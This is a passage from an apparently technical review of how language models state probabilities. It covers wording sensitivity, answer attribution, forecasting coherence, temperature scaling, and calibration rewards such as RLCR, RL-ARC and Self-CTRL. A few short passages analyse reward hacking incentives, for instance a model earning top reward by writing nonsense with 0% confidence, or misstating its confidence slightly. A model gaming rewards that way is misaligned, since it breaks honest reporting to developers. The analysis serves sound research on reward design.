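The first term is the average variance of answers to a single wording, and the second is the variance of the average answer across wordings. Suppose a model answers "yes" 90% of the time to one wording of a question and 50% of the time to another. Overall it says "yes" 70% of the time, which gives a variance of $0.7\times0.3=0.21$. The variance within each wording averages $(0.09+0.25)/2=0.17$. The remaining 0.04, about a fifth of the total, comes from the wording. Most answers aren't a plain yes or no, so Cox and colleagues turn each answer into a vector that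 represents its meaning and sum the variance across its dimensions.

They then used the total variance to predict which answers were wrong, assuming that a model is less likely to be right when its answers vary more. The table shows the AUROC for GPT-3.5 on 1,000 trivia questions and 1,000 questions that people typed into Google.

| Samples per question | Trivia | Google questions |
|---|---|---|
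| 6 answers to one wording | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 1 answer to each of 6 wordings | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 12 answers to one wording | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 3 answers to each of 4 wordings | 0.874 | 0.711 |

Six answers, one to each of six wordings, were at least as informative as twelve answers to the same wording. Raising the temperature also improved the AUROC but, unlike paraphrasing, made the answers less accurate. AUROC measures only ranking, so the improvement doesn't mean that answers with 70% agreement are right 70% of the time.

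Cox and colleagues also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and concluded that the chat model is more sensitive to wording. With two wordings and six answers to each, wording accounted for 34.0% of the base model's variance on trivia and 38.0% of the chat model's. On Google questions, the shares were 25.5% and 32.1%. By their estimate, the share would be 16.7% by chance if wording had no effect.

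These shares are weaker evidence than they seem. If all twelve answers to a question are identical, the variance is zero and the share is undefined. Cox and colleagues add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which sets the share to 50%. A chat model that repeats itself on more questions could therefore get a higher average without being more sensitive to wording. The results fit this explanation. With six wordings and two answers to each, the share expected by chance is also 50%, so identical answers no longer raise the average above chance, and the two models differ by only about one point.

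The AUROC figures in the previous section support their conclusion better. Varying the wording of the trivia questions improved the chat model's result but hardly changed the base model's, so the base model's answers to a single wording were already about as informative as its answers to many.

### Whose answer is it?

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the chat prompt attributes the answer to the model or to the user. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense showed models a question with a proposed answer, and put the answer either in the model's own earlier turn or in the user's message. They measured confidence as the token probability of "true" when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct, as a stated percentage, and as a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

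The table shows how much confidence and ECE rose on MMLU when the answer appeared as the model's own.

| Measure of confidence | Confidence, six open models | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of "true" | +15.8 points | +0.098 | +7.6 points | +0.077 |
| Stated percentage | +18.1 points | +0.179 | +11.2 points | +0.087 |
| Choice of phrase | +26.8 points | +0.261 | +22.2 points | +0.113 |

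The averages hide large differences between models. For stated percentages, the effect was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points in the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. Results for answers given as phrases exaggerate small changes, because the researchers assigned the phrases evenly spaced values from 0% to 100%. Moving up one phrase adds about 17 points, and "very high" counts as 100%.

Sycophancy would produce the opposite effect, since a model that tends to agree with its user should be more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense suggest instead that a model implicitly treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. That would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer. But in the MMLU test, the researchers supplied each of the four options in turn as the model's answer, so the model was also rating three wrong answers that it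 may never have chosen. The effect also appeared on questions without listed options, where the answers were the model's own. On grade-school mathematics problems, it raised the open models' stated percentages by 10.1 points on average.

The prompts differed in wording as well as in the position of the answer. When the answer appeared as the model's own, the prompt asked how confident the model was that "your answer" was correct, while the other version asked about "the answer". The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the chat format from that of the word "your".

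The researchers propose putting the model's answer in a user message and asking for a confidence there. This takes one extra request and no access to the weights. But the models were already overconfident, so almost anything that lowered their confidence would have improved the ECE. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every stated confidence might have done as well. It would be more useful if the change helped to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the researchers generally saw no clear separation between the two in either format.

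Presenting the answers as the user's doesn't make the model's confidences coherent. Its confidences in the four options of a question should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, they added up to between 198% and 315% on average when the answers appeared as the model's own, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar varied the prompts in their stock experiment to test how wording affects coherence. GPT-OSS-120B again gave probabilities for 14 events defined by the next day's return, usually in 14 separate conversations. With the original prompt, the mean arbitrage profit was about 0.002. The table shows how the mean profit changed when they varied one thing at a time.

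| Change to the prompt | Arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Add how often past returns fell in each of the four ranges | Lower |
| Add a three-step forecasting procedure | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline about it | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its negation together | Lower |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | Higher |
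| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Add an irrelevant remark | Higher for most remarks, by up to about ten times |

Andrews and Sarkar tested these variations only on GPT-OSS-120B, which was the most coherent of the 15 models with the original prompt. A less coherent model might respond differently.

Of the additions, only the company's name and the headline clearly give the model new information about the stock. New information shouldn't make a forecaster incoherent, because it should change the answers to all 14 questions consistently. If a headline makes a sharp fall more likely, it should make "no sharp fall" less likely by the same amount. The higher profit suggests that the headline affected the model's answers differently in different conversations. This comparison measures only coherence, so the forecasts may still have become more accurate.

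The frequencies give every conversation the same starting point, even though anyone could count them from the 60 returns already in the prompt. If past returns fell in the four ranges on 9, 21, 20 and 10 days, the shares add up to 100%, and the share for any combination of ranges is the sum of their individual shares.

The forecasting procedure told the model to do this count itself, use the shares as starting estimates and then adjust them by judgment. Surprisingly, this made the answers much less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar did not test why, but counting errors may be one cause. If the model miscounts a single day when asked about an event, but not when asked about its negation, the two probabilities add up to 1.7 points more or less than 100%. That alone allows a profit of about 0.008, four times the original average. The model could also make its answers less coherent by adjusting its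 estimates differently in each conversation.

When related questions are asked together, the model can check its answers against each other. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 100%, as should those of the four ranges. With all 14 events in one prompt, the remaining profit was about as small as rounding would produce. Adding questions doesn't reduce the profit by itself, since asking about two events with little logical connection raised it.

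Tian and colleagues' models may have had the same advantage when they listed several guesses. The models that rated the four MMLU options one at a time lacked it, which explains part of the trouble there. But it helps only with questions that someone thinks to ask together. Two users in separate conversations could each receive 14 answers that are coherent with one another but contradict the other user's answers.

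**Anchors.** Andrews and Sarkar also added to the prompt one of seven short notes from the person requesting the forecast. Profit rose most when the note said that the person felt optimistic, or that they knew little about forecasting but guessed 70%. It also rose significantly with notes about being scared, having savings in the company, drinking coffee that morning and having a phone battery at 70%. Their list of significant increases omits only the note about loving gambling.

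A guess of 70% produces contradictions because the same note accompanies every question, and 70% can't be a good estimate for both an event and its negation. Even a slight influence is enough. Suppose a model's answers are coherent and the note then moves each one 4.5% of the way towards 70%. An answer of 20% becomes about 22%, which few users would notice. But the probabilities of the four ranges now add up to 108%, and the guaranteed profit is 0.02, ten times the original average.

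This mechanism can't explain the effect of mentioning coffee, which doesn't suggest a number. It also doesn't obviously explain the effect of the person's optimism, which could even be weak evidence that they know something good about the company. A coherent forecaster could use that evidence to raise the probability of gains and lower the probability of losses, so the failure is again in applying it unevenly.

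Averaging the answers from repeated runs of the same prompt made GPT-OSS-120B only modestly more coherent, because the model gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time. Averaging helps when runs err in different directions. If one run gives 55% to both an event and its negation, and another gives 45% to both, a bettor could make a profit of 0.05 against either run, but their average of 50% for both is coherent. The averaged answers never allow a higher profit than the runs allow on average.

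A model that gives the same figure five times can therefore look more certain than it is. If the prompt mentions a phone battery, that remark affects all five answers, and only a differently worded prompt would reveal its effect. This is the reason to paraphrase a prompt rather than repeat it, though Cox and colleagues paraphrased only the question itself. If every version still contained the remark about the battery, the average would still include its effect.

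## Training models to state calibrated confidence

A better prompt helps only the people who use it. Developers can also correct a model's probabilities after training, or reward accurate confidence during training. Both approaches can greatly reduce calibration error on questions like those used to develop them, but they are less dependable on new subjects. In some small models, most of the gain comes from learning how often the model is right overall, which is easier than learning which of its answers are right.

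### Temperature scaling

Developers can also use the temperature that controls how randomly a program picks tokens to correct token probabilities. As in the first section's formula, dividing each option's logit $z_i$ by a temperature $\tau$ makes its corrected probability proportional to $\exp(z_i/\tau)$. The developer chooses the $\tau$ that gives the lowest average log loss on a set of questions with known answers. A $\tau$ above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a $\tau$ below 1 raises it. Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the model's top choice and its accuracy stay the same.

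With two options, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by the temperature $\tau$. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 90% to each of its answers to yes-or-no questions about law, but only 75% of the answers are right. The log-odds are about 2.2 for 90% and 1.1 for 75%, so a temperature of 2 corrects the error exactly.

Suppose the model also gives its chemistry answers 90% confidence, and 90% of them are right. A temperature of 2 would lower that confidence to 75%, which is 15 points too low. If the developer fits one temperature to an equal mixture of both subjects, the result is about 1.42, and every answer gets 82.5%. The ECE for the mixture is then zero, but confidence is 7.5 points too high in law and 7.5 points too low in chemistry. No single temperature can fix both subjects, because it always turns the same logits into the same probability.

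Adjusting the temperature also can't correct the model's confidence in answers that are usually wrong. On a yes-or-no question, no temperature lowers the probability of the chosen answer below 50%, even on a topic where the model is right only 30% of the time.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested how well a fitted temperature carries over to new data. They measured the token probabilities that four open models trained on human preferences gave to the options in multiple-choice exams. They fitted one temperature on similar exam questions and another on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses.

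They also propose CALM, which changes the model itself. CALM gives every token in the vocabulary its own temperature and its own shift up or down. Its training is "bilevel", meaning that it solves two nested problems. The inner problem trains the weights to give correct answers a high probability under the current temperatures and shifts. The outer problem adjusts the temperatures and shifts to maximise the entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, of the model's predictions on held-out questions. Entropy is largest when all options are equally likely.

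| Model | ECE, no correction | ECE, temperature from exam questions | ECE, temperature from Alpaca | ECE, CALM trained on Alpaca | Change in accuracy, CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 | −2.4 points |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 | +0.3 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 | −0.8 points |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 | −8.2 points |

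The temperature fitted on Alpaca left two of the four models worse calibrated than no correction. CALM improved calibration on all four, though Mistral lost 8 points of accuracy, and the results for Llama and Mistral varied considerably between training runs. When both methods could use exam questions, the single temperature had a lower ECE than CALM on every model. A developer who knows what kind of questions a model will be asked, and has enough of them with known answers, therefore has little reason to use CALM for calibration, although it raised accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points in that setting.

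CALM's outer problem never uses the correct answers. It pushes the model towards lower confidence while the inner problem counteracts this, and nothing guarantees that the two balance where confidence equals accuracy. This suits overconfident models, but it could make an underconfident model's calibration worse.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Temperature scaling and CALM adjust token probabilities, but users usually see only stated ones. Damani and colleagues train the stated probability directly. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $y=1$ for a right answer and $y=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

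$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong answer with 90% confidence loses 0.81. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q=p$, so stating the true probability gives the highest expected reward, $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the answer most likely to be correct still has the highest expected reward. If answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, the expected reward is 0.49 for A and 0.09 for B, provided the model states the correct confidence for each.

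Without the point for a right answer, the expected reward for honest confidence would be $-p(1-p)$, which is −0.21 for A but zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong. A model could then get the highest possible reward by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, created this incentive.

Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score brings the problem back. The expected reward for honest confidence becomes

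$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

An answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of $0.5-0.693\approx-0.19$. A surely wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns zero, which is better than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Giving five points for a right answer instead of one would limit the problem to answers with less than about a 2% chance, but no finite number of points removes it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. The squared error never exceeds 1, so one point is just enough to offset it.

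### RLCR inside and outside its training subject

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model from Alibaba, in two runs. One used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which can be answered only by combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The other run used 15,000 maths problems from the Big-Math collection. In both runs, the model reasoned, answered, analysed what might be wrong and then stated its confidence.

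The table compares RLCR with training that rewards only correct answers. It also includes a classifier, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. The "Other subjects" figures are averages over six question sets for the HotpotQA models and five for the maths models.

| Training data | Method | Accuracy, same subject | ECE, same subject | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
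|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Big-Math | No training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| | Correctness only, with classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
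| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The models trained only for correctness have almost the same expected calibration error (ECE) as they would if they stated 100% confidence in every answer. For example, a model that did this and got 63.0% of answers right would have an ECE of 0.37. Correctness-only training did lower the ECE on the subject used for training, but only because the model gave more right answers.

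RLCR reduced the ECE far more and lowered accuracy by less than one point on the training subject. The classifier did nearly as well there, and on maths it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR. But the classifier requires running a second large model, and its ECE was higher than RLCR's on other subjects.

RLCR's calibration on other subjects is still poor. The maths-trained model had a Brier score of 0.28 there, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. The HotpotQA-trained model did better, at 0.21.

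Calibration also worsened when Damani and colleagues prompted the HotpotQA-trained model to leave out the analysis. Its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on other datasets. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness for the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of RLCR's improvement comes from the reward. They otherwise tested RLCR models with the prompts used in training, so it is unclear whether the calibration would hold under the rewordings and irrelevant remarks that changed stated probabilities in the previous section.

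### Other training signals

RLCR learns from whether each answer was right. Other methods replace or supplement this signal.

**Token-confidence gaps.** *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) introduces RLSF, a method that uses no correct answers. A model writes ten chains of reasoning for each question. At each token of a chain's final answer, RLSF measures the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, then averages these gaps. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 give a gap of 0.85, while 0.4 and 0.35 give 0.05. RLSF then follows the usual steps of RLHF, but ranks chains with larger average gaps higher instead of using human preferences.

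This reward favours confidence whether or not the answer is right. It can improve calibration if the confident chains also contain better reasoning, which raises accuracy to match confidence, or if the model was already underconfident. The results fit this account. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, gained 6.7 points of accuracy on common-sense questions, and its ECE fell by 0.055, slightly less than the gain in accuracy. Gemma 2 2B already answered 97% of a set of easy science questions correctly but had an ECE of 0.161, so it must have been underconfident, and RLSF lowered its ECE to 0.051. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths problems, a version of Qwen2.5-7B improved from 53.7% to 58.6% accuracy, but its ECE only fell from 0.429 to 0.419, close to the 0.414 it would have had if it were certain of every answer.

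The ECE fell in four of the six pairings of model and question set and rose slightly in the other two. These figures are all for token probabilities, so they don't show whether RLSF improves stated confidence.

*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state an uncertainty close to a target probability of error for each question. To compute the target, the method samples several of the model's answers, represents each as a vector that captures its meaning, and calculates an entropy score $s$ that is higher when the meanings differ more. Platt scaling then converts the score into a probability of error, $1/(1+e^{-(As+B)})$, where $A$ and $B$ are fitted on questions with known answers. The reward is higher the closer the model's stated uncertainty is to the target, with full reward for anything within 5 points.

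A target based on the entropy of sampled answers gives the model a graded figure for each question, which may be easier to learn from than a right-or-wrong label of 1 or 0. However, a model can repeat the same wrong answer in every sample, which makes the entropy low and the target too confident. In a test on factual questions, training on right-or-wrong labels with the Brier score gave slightly better ranking than training on the entropy-based target, with an AUROC of 0.834 against 0.815, but its ECE was about twice as high.

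**Confidence in the reasoning.** *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state its confidence $r$ that its reasoning is sound, as well as its confidence $a$ in the answer. It subtracts $0.4(a-r)^2$ from the RLCR reward when the answer is right and $0.15r^2$ when the answer is wrong. A right answer therefore gets the highest reward when the model states high confidence in both, and a wrong answer reduces the reward more when the model stated high confidence in its reasoning.

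With these extra terms, a model can get a slightly higher expected reward by misstating its confidence. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest at a stated confidence of about 67%. This small bias is probably not the main reason for the method's lower ECE, because it disappears if either term is used alone, and the penalty on wrong answers alone gave an ECE of 0.15 on other subjects, slightly better than the 0.16 with both terms. The term for right answers alone gave 0.21.

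The table shows the ECE before and after training. The studies used different models and questions, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

| Study and model | Training signal | ECE, same subject | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Niekerk and colleagues, Phi-2 | Token-confidence gap | 0.251 → 0.196 | – |
| Jenane and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Right or wrong, Brier score | 0.420 → 0.157 | 0.322 → 0.333 |
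| | Spread of sampled answers | 0.420 → 0.072 | 0.322 → 0.032 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | Right or wrong, RLCR | 0.54 → 0.22 | 0.49 → 0.20 |
| | RLCR plus confidence in reasoning | 0.54 → 0.18 | 0.49 → 0.16 |

The ECE of 0.032 after training on the spread of sampled answers is the most impressive result, but it comes from one model and one outside test, GSM8K. The training also improved how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on GSM8K, raising the AUROC from 0.538 to 0.667. The untrained model reached 0.622 when it reasoned about its confidence first. Training with the Brier score produced just as good an AUROC, 0.669, so the advantage of training on sampled answers on GSM8K is that the level of confidence matches accuracy more closely.

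A doctor who gets a single answer with 40% confidence doesn't see the alternatives that make up the other 60%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-8B to give several answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. In one example, the model gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%.

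Training a model to give a set of answers reportedly makes it better calibrated over the whole set than models trained to give one answer. On medical diagnosis, the model scored 0.77 for correct answers per set, against 0.65 for three separate samples from an RLCR model, and wrote fewer than half as many tokens. But its first answer was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the RLCR model. This may be because the reward counts correct answers wherever they appear in the set and gives no bonus for putting the best one first. First-answer accuracy rose on other tasks, from 17% to 19% on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs and from 27% to 48% on programming tasks.

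### Learning an average

A model can get a low ECE just by stating its average accuracy every time, as the first section noted. Lee and Lee tested for something similar by randomly shuffling their trained Qwen2.5-7B's confidences among its answers, which keeps the overall spread of confidences but removes any information about which answers are right.

Shuffling the confidences made little difference to expected calibration error (ECE). On maths, ECE was 0.40 with correctness-only training, 0.18 with RL-ARC, and 0.19 with RL-ARC and shuffled confidences. On other subjects, the figures were 0.50, 0.16 and 0.19. Lee and Lee correctly conclude that the gains don't come solely from a flatter spread of confidences, but more than nine tenths of the reduction in ECE remained after shuffling.

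Behavioral Calibration, another method in their comparison, is an extreme case. On Big-Math, the model trained this way had 67% accuracy, an ECE of 0.03, an AUROC of 0.50 and a Brier score of 0.22. A model that stated 67% confidence for every answer would get nearly the same results. RLCR and RL-ARC were only slightly more informative on this dataset, with AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.60.

A model that learns to state its average accuracy becomes miscalibrated when the questions get easier or harder, just as a single temperature does when applied to both law and chemistry. On GSM8K, which is easier than Big-Math, the RL-ARC model was right 89% of the time but had an ECE of 0.25, compared with 0.10 for the correctness-only model. With so few wrong answers, an error that large must come mostly from underconfidence. The figures fit a model that states about 64% on nearly every question, which is close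 to its accuracy on Big-Math.

The evidence of real discrimination is better for the newer Qwen3-8B. Its average AUROC on the maths tests was 0.83 with RL-ARC, 0.76 with RLCR and 0.66 with correctness-only training. A separately trained estimator also reached 0.83 on maths without changing the model, but it fell to 0.57 on other subjects, where RL-ARC had 0.69. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question from their HotpotQA-trained model and found that the winning answer was right more often when they weighted each vote by its stated confidence than when all votes counted equally.

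### The cost in accuracy

In theory, RLCR favours the most likely answer, but that doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to solve problems as well as it would with a simpler reward. In Lee and Lee's tests, all three models were less accurate on maths after RLCR than after correctness-only training, by 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.6 for Qwen3-8B and 7.4 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. RL-ARC reduced these gaps to 0.3, 0.5 and 2.8 points. Some of the maths tests have only 30 or 40 problems, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

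The shape of the reward might contribute to the loss. If a model states its confidence honestly, raising its chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% increases the expected RLCR reward by only 0.03, compared with 0.10 when the reward depends only on correctness. Raising the chance from 80% to 90% increases the expected RLCR reward by 0.17. RLCR therefore gives a model less incentive to improve on problems it rarely solves, which could slow its progress on hard ones. None of these studies tests this explanation.

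Extra training steps can also make a model less accurate. Damani and colleagues tried a short round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR on maths, to teach the model to write better analyses of its uncertainty. The resulting model was the best calibrated of those they trained on maths, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone. Jenane and colleagues avoid this risk by generating the answers first and training only the confidence that follows. The weights they add can be switched off while the model answers, so accuracy can't fall.

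RLCR scores each answer separately, so it doesn't directly require a model's confidences in competing answers to be compatible. On HotpotQA, these confidences added up to about 100%, but on other subjects the total was often higher, even when only one of the answers could be right.

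## Training models to be coherent

A reward for calibrated confidence scores each answer separately, so it doesn't measure incoherence, which is a conflict between answers. To reduce incoherence, a developer has to compare a model's answers to related questions, then either correct the answers or train the model to give more coherent ones. Several methods make models more consistent in the ways they target, but the evidence that these methods also make models more accurate is much weaker.

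### Correcting answers with related questions

ArbitrageForecaster, which Paleka and colleagues built, leaves the model alone and changes its answers. Given a question, it works in three steps:

1. It writes related questions that a rule of probability connects to the original, such as the original's negation.
2. It asks the model for the probability of each one separately.
3. It finds the consistent probabilities that would earn a bettor the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers, and returns the one for the original question.

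For a question and its negation, the last step amounts to averaging the log-odds of two estimates. Suppose a model gives an event 50% and its negation 60%, which implies 40% for the event. The log-odds of 50% and 40% are 0 and −0.41, and their average of −0.20 corresponds to about 45%. For a question and a paraphrase, the program averages the log-odds of the two answers.

The corrected answers can still contradict each other. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program combines 50% and 60% to return about 55% for the original question, and combines 60% and 70% to return about 65% for the first paraphrase. These two answers still differ by 10 points because the program compared each question with a different paraphrase.

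Running the program on its own output reduces this problem. With $a_i$ for the log-odds the model gives to the $i$-th paraphrase in the chain, the corrected log-odds after $r$ rounds are

$$\frac{1}{2^r}\sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{r}{i}\,a_i$$

After four rounds, the answer to the original question draws on five wordings, and the answer to its paraphrase draws on four of those five. Negation is easier because negating a question twice almost restores it. A question and its negation therefore draw on nearly the same two answers from the start.

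Applying all ten checks once takes 49 model calls per question and costs about two cents with GPT-4o-mini, but four rounds would cost about $2,500. Paleka and colleagues therefore tried only a few versions, all with GPT-4o-mini, in what they call preliminary runs. The table shows the average guaranteed profit on questions from the news, where lower is better.

| Check | No correction | Negation, 4 rounds | Paraphrase, 4 rounds | Negation and paraphrase, 4 rounds | Expected evidence, 4 times |
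|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| But | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| Double conditional | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.044 |
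| Average of all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Every version improved the checks it targeted, but the effects on other checks and on accuracy were mixed. Correcting for negation cut the profit on the negation check by almost 90%, but more than doubled it on the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate.

The negation results look partly like a drift towards 50%. A forecaster that always answers 50% fails the "but", conditional and double conditional checks and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Results on all three checks got worse, and the Brier score moved towards 0.25. Drift can't be the whole explanation, because results also got worse on the "and" check, which a constant 50% passes. The negations of "A and B" questions are awkward to read, and the model may have given them too low a probability. The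 correction would then have raised the probability of "A and B" above that of A or B alone.

The expected-evidence version did best. It replaces part of a forecast with an average of the forecasts for if a related event happens and if it doesn't, which resembles making the model consider more evidence. The average profit fell on all ten checks and the Brier score improved slightly, but the share of negation checks that the forecaster failed rose from 43% to 53%. Paleka and colleagues don't regard these results as clear evidence of a benefit. They recommend comparing this version with a model that considers the same related questions before it answers, but did not do so themselves.

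### Training a model on its own consistency

Training could in principle give a model the benefit of these corrections without the extra calls. Paleka and colleagues suggest training a model on ArbitrageForecaster's output but have not tried it. *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023) reports an early experiment in training for coherence. According to Andrews, it shows that self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs, can make language models more coherent. Betz and Richardson had trained those models on synthetic data, so the result is only weak evidence about models that learn from ordinary text.

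In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) train a model to make what it says about its behaviour match what it does. One experiment addresses the gap between the probabilities a model states and the frequencies in its samples. They invented 100 named coins with biases between 0.1 and 0.9 and fine-tuned a model to produce flips of each. For 50 of the coins, the fine-tuning also included the true bias. For the other 50, the model saw only flips, so it could learn to imitate these coins without learning to say how biased they were.

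They then applied reinforcement learning to 40 of these flips-only coins and held out the other 10. The model produced flips of a coin and, in a separate prompt, stated the coin's probability of heads. If there were $h$ heads in $n$ flips and the model stated $q$, the reward was equivalent to

$$h\ln q+(n-h)\ln(1-q)$$

This reward is the logarithmic score with the model's own flips as the outcomes, and it doesn't use the coin's true bias. It is highest when the stated probability equals the fraction of heads, $q=h/n$. After seven heads in ten flips, stating 70% scores −6.1, 50% scores −6.9 and 90% scores −7.6.

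Pres and colleagues measured the match with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 if the statements are no more accurate than giving every coin the average bias, and negative if they are less accurate. They compared the result with that of a model fine-tuned on the true biases of all but the 10 held-out coins.

| Coins | Stated bias compared with | Before | After Self-CTRL | Fine-tuned on true biases |
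|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 used in Self-CTRL | The model's own flips | −0.23 | 0.65 | – |
| | True bias | −0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 10 held out | The model's own flips | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| | True bias | – | 0.63 | 0.69 |

On the held-out coins, Self-CTRL did about as well as training on the true biases, though ten coins are too few for a precise comparison. The model had learned something general about describing its own flips, not just 40 numbers. Its $R^2$ of 0.63 still corresponds to a typical error of about 15 percentage points, given that the held-out biases are evenly spaced.

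The experiment trained only the statements to fit the flips. Training the flips to fit the statements with the same reward would fail. If the stated probability of heads is 70%, each head earns $\ln0.7$ and each tail earns the lower $\ln0.3$, so the sequence with the highest reward is all heads, as with the biased coin in the first section.

A model whose stated probabilities match its flips can still be incoherent in other ways. It could correctly report that its coin lands heads 70% of the time and, in another conversation, give tails a 50% chance.

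Kim and colleagues instead train a model to be consistent over time. Their target is the drift, described in the section on updating, that appears when a model lists repeated answers to the same question and that violates the martingale property. Their fine-tuning method treats the average probabilities at a later point in the list as a fixed target for an earlier point. With $p_{\text{early}}$ and $p_{\text{late}}$ for these averages, it minimises

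$$-\sum_a p_{\text{late}}(a)\,\ln p_{\text{early}}(a)$$

which is lowest when the two are equal. If option A averages 50% on the first answer and 70% on the fifth, training moves the first figure towards 70%, whether or not A is right.

The method greatly reduced drift in Llama 3.1 8B and in OLMo 3 7B, another open model. The table shows its effect on Llama's accuracy and calibration. The training questions came from the CommonsenseQA dataset. ARC is a set of school science questions, and TinyMMLU is a small selection from MMLU. "Seeds" are answers the model gave independently beforehand, which the researchers put at the start of the list.

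| Method | CommonsenseQA: accuracy / ECE | ARC: accuracy / ECE | TinyMMLU: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 78.0% / 0.107 | 80.5% / 0.125 | 61.2% / 0.246 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50.0% / 0.127 | 62.6% / 0.162 | 46.0% / 0.176 |
| Repeated answers, 5 seeds | 78.0% / 0.197 | 80.7% / 0.126 | 61.2% / 0.128 |
| Fine-tuned, 1 seed | 78.0% / 0.114 | 81.5% / 0.194 | 62.3% / 0.123 |
| Fine-tuned, 5 seeds | 77.0% / 0.067 | 80.5% / 0.085 | 62.2% / 0.157 |

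Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not they are true, and that reducing drift doesn't steadily improve calibration. Without seeds, the probabilities settled after a few answers, but the model chose correctly far less often than when asked once. Fine-tuning with five seeds preserved accuracy and had a lower ECE than asking once on all three sets. With one seed, its ECE was higher than asking once on two of the sets.

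### Learning from a Bayesian model or from outcomes

A model can also learn coherent probabilities from an outside source, such as a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. According to Andrews's summary, language models failed to apply Bayes' rule correctly, and supervised fine-tuning on a Bayesian model's predictions dramatically improved their performance. The improvement carried over to new tasks.

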